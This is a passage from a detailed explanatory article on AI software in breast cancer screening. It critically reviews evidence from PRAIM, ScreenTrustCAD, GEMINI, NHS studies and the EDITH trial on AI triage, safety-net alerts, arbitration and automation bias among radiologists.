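Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University. In January 2026, Lång told Allegretto that her team was still working on the cost-effectiveness analysis, which must weigh the price of the software against the readings saved, and was planning to study the next screening round. The team was also reviewing the interval cancers to see which had been visible at screening. To study how the AI score affects clinician review, the investigators are running the same software on the control group's mammograms, which radiologists read without AI. They can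 then compare radiologists who knew the score with those who did not, on mammograms of similar risk, and find out whether a low score makes radiologists miss cancers or only spares healthy women a recall.

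## Germany's PRAIM study, in which AI questions a radiologist's negative reading

MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's score before they looked at a mammogram, but in Germany's PRAIM study, the strongest warning appeared only after the radiologist had assessed the images. If she judged an examination unsuspicious and the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women who attended screening at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. After excluding cancelled examinations and missing outcomes, they analysed 461,818 women, 260,739 of them with AI support. The sites' 119 radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without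 it, and the positive predictive value of a recall was 17.9% with AI and 14.9% without it. These figures are adjusted, which is important because the radiologists chose when to use the AI.

The study ran inside the national programme, which then invited women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Two readers assess each mammogram, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference that includes a head radiologist decides the case. In 2021 the programme recalled 4.2% of women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025), a review by Germany's radiation protection office (BfS). That recall rate is about twice MASAI's.

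### A label before the reading and an alert after it

The software, Vara MG, is a viewer in which radiologists read mammograms and submit their reports. It contains separate models for two functions.

The normal-triage model labels the least suspicious examinations "normal". Its developers tuned it for high sensitivity, so that few cancers would get the label, and set the threshold so that about 60% of examinations would be labelled normal. The radiologist sees the label in her worklist before she opens the images. A separate tab lists only the normal-labelled examinations, so she can read them quickly one after another.

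The safety net uses a model tuned for high specificity, and only about 1.5% of examinations exceed its threshold. The radiologist reads these examinations without any marks, and an alert appears only if she calls one unsuspicious. The alert outlines the suspicious region, and she must either change her reading or confirm it. Examinations she calls suspicious go to the consensus conference as usual. Nearly 40% of examinations get neither a label nor an alert.

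A wrong "normal" label can reassure a radiologist before she has looked at the images. A wrong safety-net alert makes her look again, and if she and the conference both accept it, a healthy woman is recalled. But the safety net cannot lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer she has already found, because it responds only to negative readings.

### What came of the alerts

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations exceeded the safety-net threshold. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, or about one in 117 examinations in the group. Radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of the cases with an alert (48%). Consensus conferences recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer. Of those cancers, 142 were invasive and 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ.

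About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. With CAD, at best one mark in thousands was useful. Radiologists have good reason to take alerts seriously when they are this rare and right this often.

These 204 cancers are better treated as an upper limit on what the safety net added. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, which is probably too strong, because an alert appeared when one radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious, and the other radiologist might have sent the same case to the conference anyway. At that limit, the safety net raised the number of cancers found in the AI group by 14%, from 1,475 to 1,679. The true gain would be smaller still if radiologists read less carefully because they expected an alert for anything serious.

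Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, and the investigators acknowledge that the rejections could have either prevented false recalls and overdiagnosis or missed chances to find cancer early. These are the study's most informative cases for judging clinician review, because in each a radiologist overruled an explicit warning.

A radiologist can also correctly dismiss a safety-net alert and still miss a cancer, because the alert may point to harmless tissue in a breast with a tumour elsewhere. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 interval cancers found after three-dimensional mammography, an AI model marked the correct place in 16 and the wrong place in 11.

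### Why it matters who goes first

The safety net tells the radiologist that the AI disagrees only after she has committed to a judgement, and the software logs whether she then changes her mind. A wrong alert therefore can't mislead her during the initial reading, and she can't take reassurance from a missing one because she doesn't yet know whether one will come. A prompt shown while she was reading could mislead her if it were wrong, and would leave no record of what she would have decided without it.

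PRAIM only partly followed the order in which the radiologist reads first and the AI responds. The AI labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" before the radiologist read them, and the radiologist could infer from a missing label that the AI had not classed the examination as normal.

Another weakness of this arrangement is that the radiologist who has just read the mammogram as negative also decides whether to act on the alert. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested a different arrangement with 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination with the top Transpara score then went to the consensus conference, whatever the two had decided.

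Both radiologists had missed ten of the 115 cancers found, so the AI certainly added those. But the conference discussed 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, and recalls rose by 149, from 689 to 838, for the ten extra cancers. PRAIM's accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for 204 cancers. Much of the difference comes from the thresholds, since about 8% of examinations got the top Transpara score. Some may also come from how cancers were counted, because PRAIM's 204 can include cancers that the other reader would have caught.

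Lehnen and colleagues also show why radiologists can't just defer to the AI. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found had features of a slow-growing type, which suggests possible overdiagnosis. The AI also missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four aggressive triple-negative ones.

### The examinations labelled normal

The software labelled 154,891 examinations in PRAIM's AI group as normal. Radiologists still read them and sent 8,032 to the consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 women. Doctors took biopsies from 82 of these women and found 20 cancers. That is one cancer for about every 7,700 examinations read, and about 94 recalled women who did not have cancer for each one who did. Among the examinations that the software did not label normal, 17% of recalls found cancer.

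Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI labelled normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. Recalls would have been 15.0% below the control group's, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% above it, compared with 17.6% in the main analysis. On these figures, having radiologists read the examinations labelled normal added very little.

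Radiologists found 20 cancers but may have missed others, because the label gave them reason to expect none. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had also rated normal, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. The difference is at the edge of what chance would produce, and the mix of readers differed between the groups, but a gap in this direction would be expected if the label made radiologists look less hard.

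The investigators suggest that the "normal" label may also reduce needless recalls through automation bias. The raw counts don't support this. Among women whose examinations the AI rated normal, radiologists recalled 1.2% in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group.

Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read examinations the AI had labelled normal, 30 seconds for unlabelled ones and 99 seconds for those above the safety-net threshold. The study could not measure reading times in the control group, so it is unclear whether the normal label saved time or those mammograms were easy to read anyway.

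### How an examination ended up in a group

PRAIM did not randomise the women. Instead, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer or the site's usual software. An examination was in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through the AI viewer, and in the control group if neither did. For 152,970 women, 59% of the AI group, only one reader used the AI viewer.

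In Vara's announcement of the study, Alexander Katalinic, one of the investigators, defends the observational design as feasible, realistic and quick to produce results on many women. But the design also created a serious problem, which the investigators discovered during the study. Some radiologists read the examinations labelled normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because annotations didn't transfer well between viewers, which was awkward at consensus conferences, and because for part of the study the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once.

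This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose two radiologists read 1,000 examinations, 600 of them labelled normal, and all six cancers are among the other 400. If they read the 600 in the AI viewer and the 400 elsewhere, the AI group has no cancers and the control group has 15 per 1,000, even if the software has no effect.

Eisemann and colleagues therefore replaced their planned analysis with overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability that it would be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had rated it normal. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by its probability of being in the control group, and each examination in the control group by its probability of being in the AI group. If a pair of readers used AI for 900 of 1,000 similar examinations, each of the 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100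 a weight of 0.9, so the weights in each group add up to 90. Examinations by readers who always or never used the AI get almost no weight.

| | AI, raw | Control, raw | AI, weighted | Control, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

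The weighting widens the gap in detection and reverses the result for recall. In the raw data, radiologists recalled 16% more women in the AI group. The "normal" rating cannot explain the reversal, because the recall rate was higher in the AI group both among examinations rated normal and among the rest (9.2% compared with 7.0%). The reversal must come from comparing the same combinations of readers with and without AI, which implies that the readers who used AI most also tended to recall more women. The adjustment is sensible, but the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on it.

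### What bias could remain

In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) rate the certainty of evidence from PRAIM and similar non-randomised studies as very low, partly because radiologists who opt for AI may differ from those who don't. In PRAIM, the choice of examinations is a bigger concern than differences between radiologists, since at least 108 of the 119 radiologists read for both groups.

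The weighting accounts only for whether the software rated an examination normal, and the remaining examinations range from slightly unclear to obviously cancerous. If radiologists moved the obvious cancers to their usual software before the conference, the control group gained cancers that were easy to find, and the study understates the benefit of AI. This could explain the odd finding that detection of grade 3 invasive cancers, the fastest-growing, was 29% lower with AI. The safety net cannot cause such a fall, but chance or the larger number of missing grades in the AI group might.

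Other figures suggest the opposite. Among examinations not rated normal, 3.7% exceeded the safety-net threshold in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The software computed these scores before anyone read the images, so AI support can't have caused the difference. The AI group may have had more visible cancers from the start, unless comparing similar readers with each other removed the imbalance.

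The control group wasn't entirely free of AI influence, because a radiologist who switched software after checking the worklist already knew that the AI hadn't labeled the examination "normal".

The increase in detection remained at 17.6% when the investigators adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and supervision, and was 19.0% when they adjusted for individual readers. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which the estimated effect should be zero, and got 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to +11.6%. They conclude that no confounding remained, but an interval that wide is compatible with a bias of several percentage points. The confidence interval for the main result, 5.7% to 30.8%, doesn't account for that possible bias.

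These doubts apply less to the safety-net counts, which don't depend on comparing the groups. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the adjusted difference of 1.0. Even if the other reader would have caught some of them, AI support probably increased detection. The evidence that it did so without raising recalls is weaker. Stefan Bunk, Vara's chief technology officer, co-wrote the paper, but the anonymised data and the code are public, so others can try different adjustments.

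### The extra cancers and the missing follow-up

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 such cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it, an increase of 68%. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and the confidence interval for that increase ran from −4.3% to +21.3%. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern here than in MASAI, where most of the extra cancers were invasive.

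Counting interval cancers would help show whether the earlier detections did any good. There is room to reduce their number. Of 2,396 German interval cancers that Byng examined in *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program*, 842 (35%) had been missed or had shown at least minimal signs on the screening mammogram. PRAIM's published analysis required only 200 days of follow-up, which is too short to count interval cancers. The investigators planned to do so after two to three years. The two-year interval ended in February 2025 for the last women screened, but no results appear to have been published by early October 2026.

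Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* claims that more than half of Germany's national screening programme already uses the company's software. According to Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Ärzte?*, a German blog article, the product gained European certification as an independent second reader in October 2025, on the basis of PRAIM. But PRAIM did not test that role, because two radiologists read every mammogram. DocCheck reports that Germany's 2025 breast cancer guideline calls for testing AI in place of double reading within the German system before adopting it permanently.

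## AI as the second reader in Sweden and the NHS, and who settles disagreements

In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists did every reading. AI can instead replace one of the two readers, and Vara's product now has European certification for this role. One person reads each mammogram, the software separately flags it or leaves it unflagged, and disagreements go to arbitration.

When the software flags a cancer that the human reader missed, the woman gets a diagnosis only if the arbitrators agree that she needs further tests. The arbitrators have similar training to the reader who judged the tissue normal, so the images may look normal to them too. Any gain in detection depends on their accepting the software's flags despite this.

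### The consensus discussions in ScreenTrustCAD

The ScreenTrustCAD study tested this arrangement at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm in 2021 and 2022. AuntMinnie's *breast ai comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that the study covered 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 and used software from the South Korean company Lunit. According to MedTech Dive, Lunit helped pay for the research.

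Two radiologists and the AI each read every mammogram, and any examination that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. Because every woman had all three readings, the investigators could compare combinations of readers without dividing the women into groups. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Recalls were also 4% lower with AI.

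Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, later looked at what the consensus discussions did with each kind of flag.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
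| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

Consensus discussions were three times as likely to recall women flagged by only one radiologist as women flagged only by the AI. But among the women recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI. The gap was smaller for invasive cancer, which was found in 13% of the women recalled after an AI flag and 3.07% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

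There is good evidence that the radiologists trusted each other too much, but less that they trusted the AI too little. When both radiologists flagged an examination and the AI did not, more than half of the women were recalled, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. Altogether, 623 recalls, nearly half of the total, followed examinations that the AI had not flagged. They yielded 18 of the 235 cancers in the table.

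The second half doesn't follow from these figures. The 86 women recalled on the AI's flag alone were the ones whose images looked most worrying to the radiologists, so the high yield among them doesn't show how many of the other 1,800 had cancer. It may have been many or almost none, and only later diagnoses can show which. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the investigators planned to count the interval cancers once enough time had passed.

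The same pattern appeared in the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, where senior readers reviewed cases that the AI had flagged after two radiologists had decided against recall. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the senior readers recalled 55 of 1,345 women (4.1%), and that 11 of the 55 (20%) had cancer. Ordinary arbitration had already cleared four of those 11 women.

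The Aberdeen readers also recorded why they dismissed flags. In 54% of dismissals, the marked area had not changed since earlier mammograms. In another 30% it looked benign, and in 7% it was calcium in a blood vessel. The readers spent under 30 seconds on most cases, but speed alone doesn't show carelessness, because they found three of the 11 cancers in reviews that short.

### Google's system in five NHS services

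In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography software on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The team included Google employees and NHS clinicians. Most of the mammograms dated from 2015 and 2016, so the team could follow the women for 39 months, which covers the NHS's three-year screening interval and the next screen. Of the 2,001 cancers they counted, the original readers had found 876, another 336 were diagnosed between screens (interval cancers), and radiologists found the remaining 789 at the next screen.

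Sensitivity was 0.541 for the AI and 0.437 for the first human reader. Specificity was 0.943 for the AI and 0.952 for the first reader. The AI flagged about 210 more women who had or later developed cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more women who did not.

Both sensitivities are lower than the 80.5% in MASAI, mostly because the follow-up was longer and included the next screen. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when measured only against cancers that the original readers had found.

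Kelly and colleagues describe the AI's specificity as non-inferior, using a margin of five percentage points. That margin is very loose. The first reader wrongly flagged 4.8% of women without cancer, so the AI could have wrongly flagged nearly twice as many and still counted as non-inferior.

The AI compared best with radiologists at women's first screens. It flagged 7.1% of these women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers. At later screens it flagged more women than the human readers, probably because the software uses only the current mammogram, while a radiologist can check whether a suspicious spot was already there three years earlier.

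The investigators also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. Total reading time fell by 32%, and cancer detection rose by 17.7% in services that arbitrate every proposed recall. But a simulation from old records can only show how many cancers would have reached arbitration or assessment, so the 17.7% is, in effect, the increase that would have occurred if the arbitrators had accepted every correct flag.

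### What 22 arbitrators did with the flags

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested that assumption using the screenings of 45,602 women from two of the five services. For each woman, they compared the two original readers' decisions with a version in which the AI's decision replaced the second reader's.

Twenty-two NHS readers then worked in pairs to settle the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration, without knowing the outcomes. They saw the current mammogram, any previous one, and the notes of the human reader or readers. In the AI version they also saw the software's outlines, but not its scores. The pairs followed the local rule, since one centre sends only disagreements to arbitration and the other sends every proposed recall.

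The table shows the number of cancers in women whom at least one reader had flagged, and the number in women whom the programme would have recalled after arbitration. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Two human readers, before | Two human readers, after | One reader and AI, before | One reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
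| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, a human reader paired with AI flagged 73 more of the interval and next-screen cancers than two human readers. After arbitration, the difference was 10. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, which met the study's test for non-inferiority but did not show an improvement. Warren and colleagues conclude that using AI as the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

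The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Warren and colleagues checked the AI's outlines in the 84 of these cases where they knew the tumour's location. In 36, the AI had outlined the wrong place, and the arbitrators were right to dismiss it. In the other 48, the AI had outlined a cancer correctly, though in 20 of these it had also marked harmless areas. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI version. A slow-growing cancer may look unchanged after three years, so comparing mammograms with earlier ones, which helps readers dismiss many false flags, probably also led them to dismiss some true ones.

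These 93 decisions removed most of what the AI had added, but I think each was reasonable on the evidence the arbitrators had. They also rejected 2,307 false AI flags, so only about one rejected flag in 26 belonged to a woman with cancer. Recalling every woman whose flag was rejected would have more than doubled the recall rate, and further tests would not have found every cancer at that stage.

The two NHS papers also allow a rough comparison with the AI alone, which was not possible in the Swedish and German trials. At these two centres, the AI alone flagged 61% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the women without cancer. When it was combined with a first reader and arbitrators, the figures were 49% and 3.2%. The clinicians spared roughly 1,700 women a false recall but lost about 85 flags on women who had or would develop cancer, which is 20 false recalls avoided for each such flag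 lost. Some of the lost flags were in the wrong place and might not have led to a diagnosis, so the loss is smaller than it appears, though there was still some.

The experiment used old cases, so no patient depended on the readers' answers. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. By the end, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the tool. Readers might dismiss fewer flags if they learned which of those they had dismissed turned out to be cancer, but that feedback would be slow in a programme that screens every three years.

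Warren and colleagues suggest that the software should use earlier mammograms, show how confident it is in each outline and name the type of abnormality. They also raise the possibility of recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. Arbitrators then couldn't overrule the AI's most confident findings, but the choice of confidence threshold would decide whether those women were recalled.

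The work fell by less than halving the readings would suggest, because arbitrations rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of examinations at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time fell by about 40%. The software also could not handle 8.7% of women, such as those with implants or extra images, who would still need two human readers.

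### Which cancers AI misses and what it flags wrongly

Arbitrators never see a cancer that both the software and the first reader judged normal, so it matters whether the software misses the same cancers as people. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, one reader plus AI flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had flagged. Thirty-five of those 40 were in the higher-risk group, which included all invasive cancers.

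Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies covering 447,676 screening examinations. Few of the studies described the missed cancers in any detail. In the one Norwegian study, the software missed 212 of 957 cancers when it flagged only examinations in the top score band. It missed 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 55% of the interval cancers. The missed tumours tended to be smaller than the ones it found, but most tumours in both groups were invasive.

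More worryingly, in a small Swedish study in the review, the software gave low scores to seven of 68 cancers that radiologists had found. Three were small, slow-growing tumours, but three others measured 20 mm. Six of the seven appeared as masses with spikes radiating from the edge, a classic sign of cancer, and were in women with dense breasts. The study used an early version of Transpara, the software that MASAI later used. Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that software can miss a cancer that a radiologist would think obvious.

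The software's false flags are easier to describe, because arbitrators see those cases. In Aberdeen they were mostly stable or benign-looking areas, calcified blood vessels and surgical scars. Twelve of the 21 readers surveyed in London complained that Google's system flagged too many calcifications, small calcium deposits that are usually harmless but sometimes an early sign of cancer. Google's system still made far fewer false marks than the older CAD software. Warren and colleagues counted 0.12 per normal examination, compared with 1.59 per examination in an earlier NHS study of CAD.

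Zeng and colleagues found that newer versions of Transpara missed fewer cancers than the early version but wrongly flagged more healthy women. A hospital that installs an update may therefore get a different balance of errors from the one it tested. The reviewers also found that studies rarely reported misplaced marks or technical failures, though misplaced marks were a major reason arbitrators in London rejected correct flags.

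Radiologists outperformed the software in an American study, described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), that ran a later version of Transpara on 26,693 standard screening mammograms. At the stricter of two thresholds, the software's sensitivity was 74.4% and its specificity 86.3%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*. The radiologists' figures were 88.6% and 93.3%. This kind of comparison favours the radiologists because their recalls determined which cancers doctors found at the time, but that can't explain why the software's recall rate was twice theirs.

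### Why estimates for interval cancers differ so much

The hope is that AI, as a second reader, will find cancers that would otherwise appear between screens. Retrospective studies test this by running the software on the earlier mammograms of women whose outcomes are known. Estimates of the share of these cancers it could find range from about 5% to more than two-thirds, mostly because the studies use different thresholds for flagging a mammogram.

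| Study | Share of examinations flagged | Share of interval cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, strict threshold | 1% | 5% |
| Sweden, looser threshold | 4% | 11% |
| NHS, Google's system | 6.5% | 25% |
| Norway, Transpara's top band | 10% | 45% |
| Denmark, Transpara above 5 | 38% | at least 68% |

The Swedish figures come from the study of 429 interval cancers by Lång, Hofvind and colleagues. The Norwegian and Danish figures come from counts in the review by Zeng and colleagues. The Danish figure is a minimum. The software missed 105 of the 1,118 cancers in the Danish study, so even if all 105 were among the 327 interval cancers, it flagged the other 222.

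No programme could recall 38% of the women it screens. A tool that flagged 38% of examinations at random would also flag 38% of the interval cancers, so much of the apparent success at such a threshold is due to chance. But the threshold doesn't fully explain the results. In a Spanish study in the same review, Transpara flagged 28% of examinations but only two of 15 interval cancers.

The estimates also depend on what counts as finding a cancer. Google's system flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers in the five NHS services, but only 58.1% of those flags marked the tumour. Counting only cancers marked in the right place lowers the figure to about 15%. The Swedish figures already count cancers this way.

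The reported share also depends on which interval cancers a study includes. When screens are three years apart, as in the NHS, more interval cancers will have started growing after the mammogram than when they are two years apart, and no reader could have found those. A study that includes only interval cancers with visible signs on the earlier mammogram will report a higher share than one that includes them all.

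The percentages in the table don't account for arbitration. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the reader and the AI between them flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, but the arbitrators would have recalled 8.8% of all interval cancers, compared with 5.9% with two human readers. For a programme that plans to keep arbitration, this gain of about three percentage points is a better guide than the table, although it rests on a difference of four women.

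### When the old threshold no longer fitted

Kelly and colleagues also connected Google's system to 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. It assessed 9,266 examinations, but the readers never saw its results, so nobody's care changed. Half of the AI's readings were ready within 18 minutes of the examination, while the first human reading typically took two days.

The investigators had set the AI's thresholds with mammograms from about 2016, and in the first two weeks the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. In a service that screens 25,000 women a year, a rise in the share flagged from 6.5% to 12% would give arbitrators nearly 1,400 extra cases to review, almost all of them false alarms.

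The software distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as it had before. Its AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the older mammograms when the investigators used a comparable follow-up. But the AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so if every score rises a little, it stays the same even though many more healthy women score above a fixed threshold.

Newer X-ray machines were one cause. Even in the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's previous model. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, which widened the gap. The mix of women varied from week to week as well.

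The investigators raised the thresholds, aiming for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, which was 4.7% at both services. The AI's rate fell to 6.7% at one service, just meeting the target, but only to 10% at the other.

The investigators used recall rate because a service can measure it within weeks. Sensitivity takes longer to measure. A higher threshold flags fewer healthy women but also leaves some cancers unflagged, and those cancers may not appear for three years. The London deployment included only 73 cancers and followed the women for three months, so it could show that the new thresholds reduced flags but not how many additional cancers went unflagged.

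In Aberdeen, the vendor recommended recalibrating its software before the GEMINI study began, but there was no time to get the change approved. The AI flagged 14.6% of examinations, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The hospital then paused changes to its X-ray machines until the study ended. This is sensible for a few months of research, but a screening programme can't put off upgrades indefinitely, so someone will have to keep checking the AI's threshold for flagging examinations.

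### The EDITH trial

In November 2026 the NHS began recruiting for a much larger test, the EDITH trial. It is to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 UK sites over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Cambridge University Hospitals, the first site to open, is leading the trial with the universities of Warwick and Cambridge. The government is paying £10 million for it.

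Two specialists currently read each NHS mammogram. The EDITH trial will test whether AI can reduce that to one for most women, with NHS staff still making every clinical decision. The investigators have tested four AI systems for accuracy. Women receive information about the trial with their screening invitation and can opt out.

EDITH should be large enough to answer the question that MASAI left open. About three in every 1,000 women screened by the NHS have an interval cancer in the following three years. If half of the 700,000 women have AI-supported reading, each group should have roughly 1,000 interval cancers, compared with fewer than 100 in each MASAI group. With simple randomisation, the trial would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in interval cancers. The chance would be lower if the investigators assigned whole clinics rather than individual women,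 or if the four AI systems differ much in quality.

EDITH can also show what arbitrators do with AI flags when the decision affects a real patient. If the investigators record each dismissed flag and match it to later diagnoses, they can count how many dismissals were mistakes, in far larger numbers than the 93 in Warren and colleagues' experiment. They can also see how well thresholds work across 30 sites with different machines.

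A specialist will still see every scan, so the trial will have no group in which the AI works alone. The recall, detection and workload figures should come out first. Recruitment is due to run until about the end of 2029 and screens are three years apart, so the count of interval cancers can't be complete before late 2032.

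## Experiments with radiologists shown right and wrong AI answers

Even in a trial as large as EDITH, the AI's mistakes accumulate slowly, because few of the women have cancer and the software finds most of the cancers. Researchers can study the mistakes sooner by asking radiologists to read a test set with many wrong AI answers. This measures automation bias directly, but it can't show how often the bias harms patients, because the AI is wrong far more often in these test sets than in a screening programme.

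For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a BI-RADS category supposedly from an AI. The category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

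| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category for over half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, the kind of error that sends healthy women for tests.

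These falls are large, but part of them would occur even in a reader who combined the evidence perfectly. The radiologists had just seen the supposed AI get ten mammograms right in a row. An ideal reader would therefore rely on it when a mammogram was ambiguous, and would be wrong more often when it was wrong. Establishing over-reliance requires unaided readings of the same mammograms, so that the losses from wrong suggestions can be weighed against the gains from right ones. Dratsch and colleagues instead compared mammograms shown with right suggestions to different mammograms shown with wrong ones.

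### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham studied ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and then six weeks later with software from Lunit, the company that supplied ScreenTrustCAD. The software outlined every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100, and cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

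The investigators chose the cases to include errors by the AI. The software had marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14. It had wrongly marked 14 healthy women and correctly left six unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so the typical reader found ten of these cancers unaided and only five or six with AI. On the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, although one would expect false marks to cause more false recalls. Readers correctly cleared about three of these women unaided and five or six with AI.

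One likely reason for this asymmetry is that readers can check a spot the AI has marked and dismiss it if they see, for example, a harmless calcification, but they have nothing to check when a mark is missing. The marks also came with scores, and a low score may reassure readers rather than alarm them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

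That example suggests one explanation for both results. If readers assume an unmarked region is probably harmless, they will dismiss some of their own false suspicions, which raises specificity. They will also dismiss some correct ones, which lowers sensitivity for cancers the AI missed.

All ten readers used the AI in the second round, so the order of the readings is another possible explanation for the results. If the readers had become less willing to recall women by then, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity risen without any influence from the AI. A change of 32 percentage points seems too large for that alone, but the investigators could have excluded this explanation by having half of the readers start with the AI.

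The changes in gaze were tiny. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Fixations were also 0.02 seconds shorter in some cases, which were the false alarms according to Taib and colleagues' abstract but the missed cancers according to AuntMinnie. A 6% fall in the fixation rate can hardly explain why sensitivity nearly halved, although Pesapane wrote that the eye-tracking had explained the mechanism and that "the visual search itself contracted". More probably, many readers looked at the tumour and judged it differently, but these averages cover whole mammograms and could hide a larger change at the tumour itself.

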